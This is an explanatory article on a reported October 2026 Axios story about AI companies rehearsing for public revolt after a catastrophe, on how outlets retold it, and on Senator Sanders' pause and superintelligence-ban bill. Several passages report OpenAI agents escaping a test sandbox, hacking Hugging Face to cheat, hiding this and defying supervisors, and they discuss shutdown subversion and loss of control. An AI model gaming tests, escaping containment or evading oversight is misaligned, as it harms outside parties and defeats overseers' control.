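# The October 2026 report that AI companies were planning for a public revolt after a catastrophe, and Bernie Sanders' call for a pause

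## What Axios reported on 9 October 2026, and how others retold it

In the autumn of 2026, a few American companies were building some of the world's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and senior people at those companies had said publicly that the technology was moving too fast to keep safe. On 9 October, the news site Axios reported that executives at several of these companies were also privately working out how voters and politicians would react if AI caused a disaster. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont responded by demanding that Congress halt the development of advanced AI.

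The two companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is led by Dario Amodei. Both work on advanced AI, or frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their successors. More and more of these systems operate as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Sanders is an independent senator who caucuses with the Democrats and has twice sought their presidential nomination. When Axios published its report, Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, and the midterm elections were less than four weeks away.

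Sanders wants both a pause and a ban. In this debate, a pause is a temporary legal halt to developing more capable AI, which would end once stated conditions were met. A ban is permanent and applies to superintelligence, usually understood as AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill with a lower threshold, under which AI that matches human ability would count as superintelligence.

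### The disaster the planners have in mind

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, wrote that top executives at several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were privately working through what might happen if a "catastrophic AI event" turned voters and politicians against them. She did not name the other companies. She did not define the phrase either, but her examples make it clear enough that it means a large, real-world harm caused by AI. The executives think the most likely such event is a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks or the internet, or even from power and water.

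In a scenario exercise, staff rehearse their response to an imagined crisis. Curi noted that many companies do this and that the Pentagon has run war games for decades. She found it unusual, though, that many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is bound to happen. She wrote that the first serious harm from unsafe AI would turn an already wary public further against the technology and against Amodei and Altman personally, and that President Donald Trump would also suffer for his reluctance to regulate.

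Such a crisis could begin inside a company, if a swarm of rogue agents broke out of an internal testing environment. That would be loss of control, in which an AI system does harm by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. It could also begin with a person who finds an unexpected way to do damage with a model already on the market. That would be misuse, because the AI is only a tool. Curi expected a "blame game" in either case.

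Curi's example of misuse came from South Korea. A hacker from China allegedly used AI tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, with reported breaches at two banks. The hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help find places to sell the data. Curi took these details from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike and offered the case as a sign of how much damage one person can do. The case falls far short of the disaster the planners fear. The hacker stole records but shut nothing down, and used the American model only after the theft.

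Curi gave no comparable example of loss of control, but a suitable one appears in *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), a retelling of her report by Raw Story, a left-leaning American news site. Earlier in the year, two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. To cheat on the test they were taking, they hacked into a different AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI described this as an "unprecedented cyber incident". In this case nobody had told the models to attack anyone, and the target was a real company outside the test, but the public lost no essential service.

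### What the companies expect from Washington

The planners assume that the Democrats, strengthened by the midterms, "will move fast to shut down AI" but will find this hard. Many members of Congress are old and, in Curi's words, "out of touch with the AI revolution". The world economy is already fragile and has come to depend heavily on the construction of AI infrastructure, so slowing that construction could hurt it. Many open-weight models are also in circulation, and no company or government can recall them because anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Most cybersecurity professionals, Curi wrote, think that only AI can counter the harmful use of such models.

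It is hard to tell how much of this is the planners' thinking and how much is Curi's own analysis, because she put all of it under the heading of what the planners assume and didn't attribute the individual points to anyone. The difference matters a little because a company could use every one of these obstacles as an argument against a shutdown.

The planning includes red-teaming, a deliberate search for the worst that could happen. But Curi reported that it "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress", which sounds much closer to lobbying than to a war game. The executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws and policies that American leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe. They are in effect preparing for what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden and visible disaster that pushes a neglected problem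 onto the political agenda.

Curi described proposals that might then be considered. She counted a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development among the most "heavy-handed" Democratic ideas. Another proposal would require a kill switch to shut down an AI system in an emergency. It has support in both parties and from part of the industry, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. The companies expect divided politics even if Democrats control both the House and the Senate, because Democrats disagree among themselves. But a Democratic aide pointed out to Curi that the parties had worked together during the COVID pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis.

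### What supports each claim

Readers of the report can easily treat three claims as one: that the companies hold such exercises, that many insiders think a major incident is inevitable, and that many expect one within a year. Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Curi that the company runs "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". This is the only statement from an AI company in the report, and it covers less than the headline. The spokesperson did not say that any scenario involves a public revolt, that top executives take part, or that the exercises have anything to do with Congress. Those claims come from Curi's unnamed sources. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi cited no internal document and did not describe any particular exercise with a date, a script or a list of participants.

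The belief that a major incident is inevitable also comes from unnamed people. Curi attributed it to "many top AI researchers and executives" and gave no number. She linked the word "inevitable" to an Axios article of 15 September, so she may have been drawing partly on earlier reporting. OpenAI's spokesperson seemed to push back, saying the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" and serve to prepare it for a variety of circumstances. But the spokesperson was describing how OpenAI runs its exercises, not what its researchers believe, so both statements can be true.

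Curi attributed the timing to "many AI industry insiders," who expect a major event within six to 12 months. Twelve months from publication is October 2027. Curi again gave no names or numbers, and "industry insiders" may be a wider group than the researchers and executives who think an incident is inevitable. People who think that don't necessarily expect one within a year. Curi also didn't report how confident the insiders were, and they may expect an event within a year while still allowing a fair chance of being wrong.

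Curi wrote of a "catastrophic" event when she described the planning, but of a "major incident" and a "major event" when she described what people believe will happen. She may have meant the same thing throughout. If not, some of her sources may have been expecting something on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, rather than cities without power or water.

This does not make the report doubtful as journalism. People who discuss their employer's crisis planning rarely want to be named, and an editor at Axios may well know who the sources are. But outsiders cannot tell how many there were, how senior they were, or what they hoped to achieve by talking. An employee who wants stricter rules and an executive who wants Congress to take briefings from the industry would both have reason to say that a disaster is close.

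### One report, many headlines

Axios published the story at 5:30 a.m. Washington time, and within a day and a half news sites in Pakistan, Russia, Turkey and the United States had repeated it. The retellings that describe the planning in any detail all trace back to Curi and cite no other source for it. A reader who searched for the story could easily have mistaken this repetition for confirmation by many newsrooms.

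The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026) appeared in Pakistan less than three and a half hours after the original. According to its subheading, AI leaders believe that a major incident is "inevitable within the next 6 to 12 months". Nobody in Curi's report holds that view. The News International combined the certainty of one claim with the deadline of another, producing a claim more alarming than either. The same article quotes OpenAI's statement that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, so an attentive reader could have noticed the inconsistency.

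Two state-run outlets also picked up the story on 9 October. The full headline of *Top AI Firms Planning for Response to Public Revolt* (2026), from the Russian state's foreign news service Sputnik, ends with the plural "Reports", but the article names only Axios as a source for the planning. Sputnik also attributed to Axios the claim that Trump dismisses the dangers of AI to keep the American lead over China, whereas Curi had written only of Trump's reluctance to regulate. Sputnik then added an unsourced list of incidents involving OpenAI's models, including attempts to hack government websites in Australia and Canada.

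The text of *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, is more restrained than Curi's report. In it, insiders say that an incident "could" occur within six to 12 months, whereas Curi's insiders believed that one will. In the subheading, however, executives fear a cyberattack on banking, internet access, electricity or water within that same period. This combines the insiders' time frame with the executives' worst case.

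The table sets out what became of the two disputed claims, and of OpenAI's reply, in the fuller retellings.

| Outlet | "Inevitable" | Six to 12 months | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curi, for Axios | Many researchers and executives believe it; no date | Many insiders expect a major event | Quoted |
| The News International | Merged with the time frame | Merged with "inevitable" | Quoted |
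| Sputnik | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Anadolu | Left out | Softened in the text, given to executives in the subheading | Left out |
| Raw Story | Kept as a separate claim | Kept as a separate claim | Paraphrased |

So Raw Story was the most accurate on the substance, despite a headline about "war-gaming" and an event that "insiders call inevitable". Curi had predicted in her own voice that a blame game would follow any disaster. Raw Story and Sputnik both made the small change of saying that the companies or their planners expect to take the blame, which makes them look more cynical than she had shown them to be.

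Other outlets changed the story in their headlines and summaries. In *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) wrote that the companies were conducting "Pentagon-style war games", whereas Curi had mentioned the Pentagon to show how common such planning is. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* continues with a reference to "a runaway AI wreaking havoc". This leaves out misuse by people, which was the subject of Curi's only worked example.

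Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) consists of two sentences quoted from Axios and one line of opinion, that no preparation will save the companies from a break-up once Americans associate AI with the collapse of infrastructure. Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026) links to a copy of Curi's article on Yahoo, published under another site's name.

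### Sanders' post, and what followed

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported Sanders' response on 10 October in *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (2026). "They're racing to build a technology they can't control and that threatens humanity," the senator wrote of the companies. He added, "CONGRESS MUST PAUSE ADVANCED AI DEVELOPMENT NOW."

The post adds no evidence about the planning, and it repeats a demand Sanders had made before. In a letter his office released in August, he told the heads of three AI companies that their continued race was "absurd, irresponsible and extremely dangerous". He reminded them that leading scientists at their own firms had recently asked for an international "pause button". On 3 September he announced a bill that his office said would "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI". According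 to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed or denied anything further about the October planning, and no other newsroom seems to have found its own sources for it. Axios did return to the mood inside the two companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen people familiar with their internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

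Her report appeared on 24 November. Its sourcing is easier to assess than the October story's because it gives an approximate number of sources and quotes one researcher at some length. This time Anthropic commented, and a spokesperson told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The article makes it more believable that many people inside these companies are frightened. But it is about whether they can control their own models, and it does not corroborate the October claims about a disaster within a year or rehearsals of a public revolt.

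It also drew another post from Sanders, which is easy to confuse with his October post because the demand is nearly the same. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, collected the reactions of four senators on 25 November. Only Sanders called for a halt. He wrote that the people creating AI feared it "could soon escape their own control", and again told Congress to pause advanced AI development. Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, asked for safeguards and for independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, both Democrats, called for immediate action.

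## The case for pausing now

Sanders was demanding a pause well before the news about crisis planning. On 3 September, five weeks before Axios published its report, Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, had given readers of his newsletter the reasoning behind it. The argument has three premises:

1. The companies that build advanced AI admit that they cannot fully control it.
2. A superintelligent system that escaped human control would endanger people everywhere, whichever country built it.
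3. It is irresponsible to let anyone make a technology more powerful while they are losing control of it, when the possible harm is this great.

He concludes that the government must pause advanced AI development at once and ban superintelligence for good.

Most of Sanders' evidence supports the first premise, and nearly all of it comes from the industry. Amodei said in January that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control". In July more than 1,000 scientists at the top AI companies warned of a real risk that AI's abilities would grow beyond anyone's understanding or control. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, thinks humans are unlikely to still be in charge in ten years. Sanders also quoted messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another during the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

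Sanders writes that company leaders acknowledge they "are losing control", which goes further than any of these statements. Amodei did not say that Anthropic had lost control of anything, the scientists described a risk, and Musk made a forecast. OpenAI came closest when it commented on the escape, saying that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

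Axios noted that some critics regard executives' talk of doom as more hype for the AI industry. If they are right, Sanders has mistaken marketing for an admission of danger. But people who give something up to speak are harder to suspect of promoting the industry. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he no longer believed that anyone could develop the technology safely, Common Dreams reported.

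Sanders argues for a pause as a precaution, without claiming that a catastrophe is likely. In a Senate speech, he allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This argument can succeed even if the chance of disaster is small, provided that the disaster would be bad enough and a pause would do comparatively little harm. But almost any harm looks small beside the end of humanity, so if a bare possibility of extinction were enough, the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution. The argument therefore works only if the risk is more substantial than that.

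Sanders' argument also depends on a premise he rarely defends, that a pause would make the disaster less likely. Someone who expects a less careful foreign developer to take the lead during a pause could accept his other three premises and still oppose pausing.

Sanders and Casar also compare AI with businesses and products that are already regulated. Casar has called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders told the Senate that every state would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, and that the authorities would investigate a manufacturer whose toys killed or injured children. In both of his examples the authorities act after people are harmed, whereas he wants Congress to act beforehand. New medicines would be a closer comparison, because their makers need approval before selling them.

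The October report suited this argument well. Sanders had spent part of the summer asking the companies to stop voluntarily, and now their executives were apparently preparing for public anger while they kept building AI. His post did not spell out the connection, but if the executives do expect a disaster, that supports his first premise and gives reason to doubt that they will ever stop voluntarily.

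The planning is weaker evidence for a pause than it looks, because a company can rehearse for a disaster without expecting one. The insiders' belief that a major incident is inevitable would help Sanders' case much more, but it comes from unnamed sources.

### How the demand grew during 2026

On 25 March, Sanders introduced S. 4214, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York. Data centers house the computers on which companies train and run AI models, so a freeze on construction would eventually limit how far the models could grow. The bill would not stop a company from training a more powerful model in the data centers it already had.

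The conditions for lifting the moratorium went beyond safety. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Congress would first have to ensure that AI was safe and effective, that workers shared in the economic gains, and that AI did not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar safeguards.

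Sanders was already relying on the developers' words. A summary of the bill, *Section by Section* (2026), begins its findings with warnings from Musk, who likened AI to "summoning the demon", and from Amodei, who predicted it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The March announcement also cited Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to slow down. Hassabis would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei favored trying to slow down if other countries did.

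The bill stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee after being referred there on the day Sanders introduced it. In the spring, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 4214* (2026), listed no cosponsors and no further action.

In April, American and Chinese experts met to discuss the international side of the problem, which has been part of Sanders' case ever since. In June he returned to who profits. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes a bill that would give the public half the ownership of the largest AI companies, financed by a one-time tax on their stock. The bill is somewhat at odds with a pause, because the public would own half of several companies whose most important work Sanders wants to stop. But it fits his other complaint, that a handful of "oligarchs" are making the decisions and will collect the gains.

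The letter of 10 August asked Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to honor promises that their companies had already published. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* later set out the wording. In 2025 Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems went beyond what they could operate safely. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, if the technology outpaced its safeguards. If the three men did not act, Sanders wrote, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will". Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, observed that he was not asking them to accept a new principle.

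Every one of these pledges is conditional, and each company judges for itself whether the condition holds. Stanciuc pointed out that OpenAI had acted on its own judgment the week before, when it slowed the release of a model called Astra because internal tests could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. No major lab had voluntarily held back a model over cyber risk before. So Sanders' office was unfair when it wrote in September that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their words. Still, delaying a release is a much smaller step than halting development, and OpenAI released Astra after only a short delay, on 3 September.

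Stanciuc also found a tension between Sanders and the industry employees he often cites. More than 1,200 of them had signed a petition asking Washington to help build an international mechanism for pacing AI development, arguing that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. That is a good reason for any one company to ignore the August letter, but it is a weaker objection to an act of Congress, which would bind all the American companies at once and leave only their foreign rivals free to continue.

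Within weeks, Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day of Astra's release. The full bill followed on 23 September. In between, he hosted an expert briefing for his colleagues and attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including the former White House adviser Steve Bannon.

Some outlets have the wrong date for the bill's introduction. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, both reported that Sanders introduced it on 3 September. His own office called the bill "forthcoming" that day, and Axios noted that he had not yet released the full text. Casar's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, dates the introduction to 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described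 the proposal that afternoon as not yet numbered, and later coverage gives neither a bill number nor a list of cosponsors. The date matters because the bill's most important definition seems to have changed between 3 and 23 September.

After the October post, Sanders gave a speech calling AI a "national emergency" that required "immediate and bold action" from Congress. Giella dated it only to a Tuesday, almost certainly 1 December. In her headline, Sanders declares an emergency, but a senator has no power to do that, and he was describing the situation as he saw it. He suggested that the November outages, which had disrupted banks, air travel and email, might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns", although the Trump administration maintained that they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. He proposed the same remedy as in September.

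### What the bill would do

Sanders' bill, as introduced, would permanently prohibit anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system would count as superintelligent if it outperformed humans at cognitive work in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it performed elsewhere.

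The second definition depends on what a system could do, so a system could meet it regardless of what its developer intended. It would also be very hard to apply, because a regulator can't safely test directly whether a system could disempower humanity. The regulator would have to infer that ability from narrower tests, such as whether the system can break into computer networks or evade its supervisors.

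The pause covers a wider class of systems, those trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Ten thousand chips each performing 10^15 operations a second would reach that threshold in less than 12 days, so a company with a large data center could cross it easily, but a small firm or a university would find it much harder. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

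A threshold of this kind is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Neither condition requires anyone to have worked out how to control advanced AI. Yet the argument for the bill is that companies should not build more powerful systems because they cannot control them. Hiring officials and publishing rules would meet that objection only if the rules were strict enough to keep uncontrollable systems from being built, which depends heavily on who writes them. A president who wanted the race to continue could fill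 the department quickly and issue lenient rules, while one who neglected the department could prolong the pause for years.

The department would have a seat in the cabinet and take technical advice from a board of experts. Sanders and Casar listed its main duties in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command or carry out unauthorized cyberattacks, and would supervise the removal of those capabilities. If anyone built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction.

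After the pause, companies would work under a licensing system. According to Stan, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reported that firms would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Companies currently make these decisions themselves, under voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. Casar objected that no other industry works this way.

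An individual who broke or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explained as forced dissolution.

The bill would commit the United States to preventing superintelligence worldwide through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls. The new department would work on the agreements with the State Department. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits on AI with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who was on a state visit to Washington the week the bill came out. Trump had just told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Congress can declare a treaty American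 policy, but it would still need a president willing to negotiate one.

### Whether it would outlaw models already in use

The claim that the bill would ban AI for merely matching human ability is true of the early summary of 3 September, but apparently no longer true of the bill itself. The summary's definition of superintelligence included any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Three weeks later, Stan and Roll Call both described the bill as covering systems that do better than humans, and Stan wrote "most" domains where the summary had "a broad range".

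Astra shows how much the change matters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on its release that it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI equal to human reasoning. If he was right, Astra was already a superintelligence under the wording Sanders published that same day. Deploying it would have been illegal, and the new department would have had to oversee its destruction. Brockman had a commercial interest in praising his company's product, and there is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence. But a definition that might cover a newly launched product would have made the "permanent ban on superintelligence" a ban on much of the current industry. Under the later wording, a system that only equaled human ability would be legal.

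The later wording is still loose, since the accounts of it do not specify which humans a system must beat or how a regulator should count domains and tasks. A chatbot that can answer questions on contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar already covers more subjects than any one person, though a specialist may do better in each. Such a system might already outperform an average adult in most of the tasks that officials put on a list, but it might be years away from outperforming the best expert in every field. A company facing dissolution would want to know which comparison applied before training its next model.

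The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" may matter more than either definition. According to Roll Call, the list includes a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Casar presented the list as an outright ban on systems that show such characteristics, while Stan described the ability to self-modify only as a warning sign.

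The difference is large because current models can deceive people. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, as Axios reported, and acknowledged to one another that they were defying their supervisors' instructions. A ban on every system capable of deception would cover models the public already uses, however the bill defines superintelligence. If the bill only tells the department to look out for deception, those models could stay on the market while officials watched them.

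The same confusion appeared on 3 September. The press release from Sanders' office included systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban, but under the one-page summary published with it, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability. A developer could comply with the summary's version by fixing its model, whereas the press release's version would require it to withdraw the model.

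The pause raises fewer problems of this kind. Stan described it as a pause on work, so companies could presumably keep selling models they had already finished, at least until they needed a charter.

### Who supports it

Sanders and Casar gave the bill first to the Associated Press, along with statements from supporters inside the industry. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), which carries the AP story, names two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but stressed that he was not speaking for his employer, thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. He thought a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable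 future", a more cautious position than that of the bill, which would make the ban permanent.

Calling for a law that would halt your own employer's main line of work takes some courage, so these endorsements are better evidence of sincere alarm than chief executives' public statements. But they do not show how common the view is. The Associated Press mentioned "a number of" current employees and experts without giving a total. The 1,200 employees who signed the summer petition should not be added to the count, since they asked for an international arrangement and may well dislike a pause that begins with the United States alone.

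Some people outside the companies who share Sanders' fears have not fully backed his call for a pause. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had argued earlier in September for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also wanted an agreement with China, but one limited to basic inspections and safety standards.

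In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a separate plan for a pause. The same month, two Democratic governors who may run for president in 2028 chose to regulate AI instead. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan, and Gavin Newsom of California ordered his state to speed up a law that provides for independent oversight of AI companies.

In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an op-ed published by his Senate office, Sanders attributed how little Congress has done to the AI industry, which he wrote had already spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting. Money may be part of the reason, but the Associated Press pointed to a more immediate obstacle, which was that Republicans controlled Congress when he introduced his bill and lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. If the bill has not become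 law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

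## The companies' case for preparing and for shaping the rules

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have defended the planning that Axios described, apart from OpenAI's short statement about "preparedness exercises". But there is a good case for it. A company whose product might help someone cut off a city's power ought to know in advance who would take the call and who has the authority to switch the product off. Banks, hospitals and armed forces all rehearse for emergencies. If AI executives do expect a disaster, not rehearsing for one would be much worse.

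The developers also see new dangers before anyone else. Axios' September *Behind the Curtain* column noted that the big companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them. Banks, power companies and members of Congress can't prepare for abilities they don't know about, so the AI companies have to do some of the preparing themselves and tell others what they have learned.

The same reasoning supports the part of the planning that looks most like lobbying. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. If Congress is that slow, it needs to start learning about AI before the crisis. Afterward, its members would be voting under intense public pressure on a technology that many of them barely understood. They might order American companies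 to shut down their models and then find that the attacker was using an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

This is a fair argument for educating Congress, but it doesn't show that the companies should do the teaching. A company's briefing on why a shutdown would fail could be accurate and still leave out the measures the company would dislike most. Senators can also learn from other people, including the experts who briefed them in September at Sanders' invitation.

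### What an exercise involves

The simplest scenario exercise is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a crisis without touching any live system. The organizers choose an event and decide what they want to test, such as how quickly the company could cut off an attacker. They then bring together the people who would have to act, usually security engineers, lawyers, press officers and an executive with the power to take a product offline.

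A facilitator describes an opening situation, such as a regional bank losing its payment systems in an attack that seems to come from accounts on the company's own programming agent. The participants explain what they would do, using the contact lists and legal powers they actually have. The facilitator periodically adds news that a second bank has failed, a reporter has called, or a hospital has warned that it depends on the same model the company is about to switch off. The participants must then choose between stopping the attacker and keeping the hospital running, the kind of decision a company would rather not face for the first time in a real emergency.

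Observers record each decision and delay. Afterward the group reviews what went wrong, makes someone responsible for fixing each problem, and runs the exercise again later to see whether the fixes worked. The exercise is of little use without this follow-up.

In its statement to Axios, OpenAI did not say how closely its exercises follow this pattern or, more importantly, what their purpose is. A company can prepare to prevent a disaster, to limit the damage once one has begun, or to manage the political consequences. The public has an interest in the first two, but the third mostly benefits the company, except where it also leads to better laws.

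Curi's report mainly documents the political planning, citing unnamed sources. The red-teaming she mentioned could serve any of the three purposes. She reported nothing about procedures for shutting down a model, or about arrangements with the banks and power companies that an attack might hit. The companies may still have made such preparations, since Curi was writing about politics and may not have asked.

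Other steps by the companies are better evidence of prevention. OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. OpenAI said the same day that it would match the promise, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

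The evidence on damage control is thinner. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. He called this "the big issue" and said that OpenAI was not alone in lacking a policy. He wanted one, and the company said it was working on it. Without a policy, a company can still warn victims privately, but outsiders have no assurance of hearing about a dangerous failure in time to protect themselves. Early warning could make a great difference in a cyberattack on essential services.

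### What the leaders asked governments to do

Some executives were privately planning for a revolt while their companies' leaders publicly asked governments to help slow the technology down. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

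Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him. The agents involved had done little economic damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with similar aims could cause a catastrophe.

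He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic would do so at once, and governments should require the others to follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they complied.

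Amodei wanted companies to keep developing models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sanders' bill, by contrast, would make companies stop until its conditions were met.

Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind. When others called for a pause in 2023, he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. He now considers current models a "gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument for slowing down than the claim that AI is frightening, because it gives a purpose for the delay. But it depends on researchers making enough progress in that time, which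 is not guaranteed.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favorably on the day the essay appeared. On 21 September OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States, according to Jordan Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* on Auton AI News. Two days later, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Amodei asked the world's governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

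The American government refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, disagreed. He said the executives were admitting in their speeches that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that they were right.

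The companies got something much weaker from Washington that month. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) pointed out. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

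In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for frontier AI generally. The first three would mostly give the public and the government information about what a company is doing. The speed limit would be a more serious concession if Congress adopted it, because it could stop a company from doing something it wanted to do.

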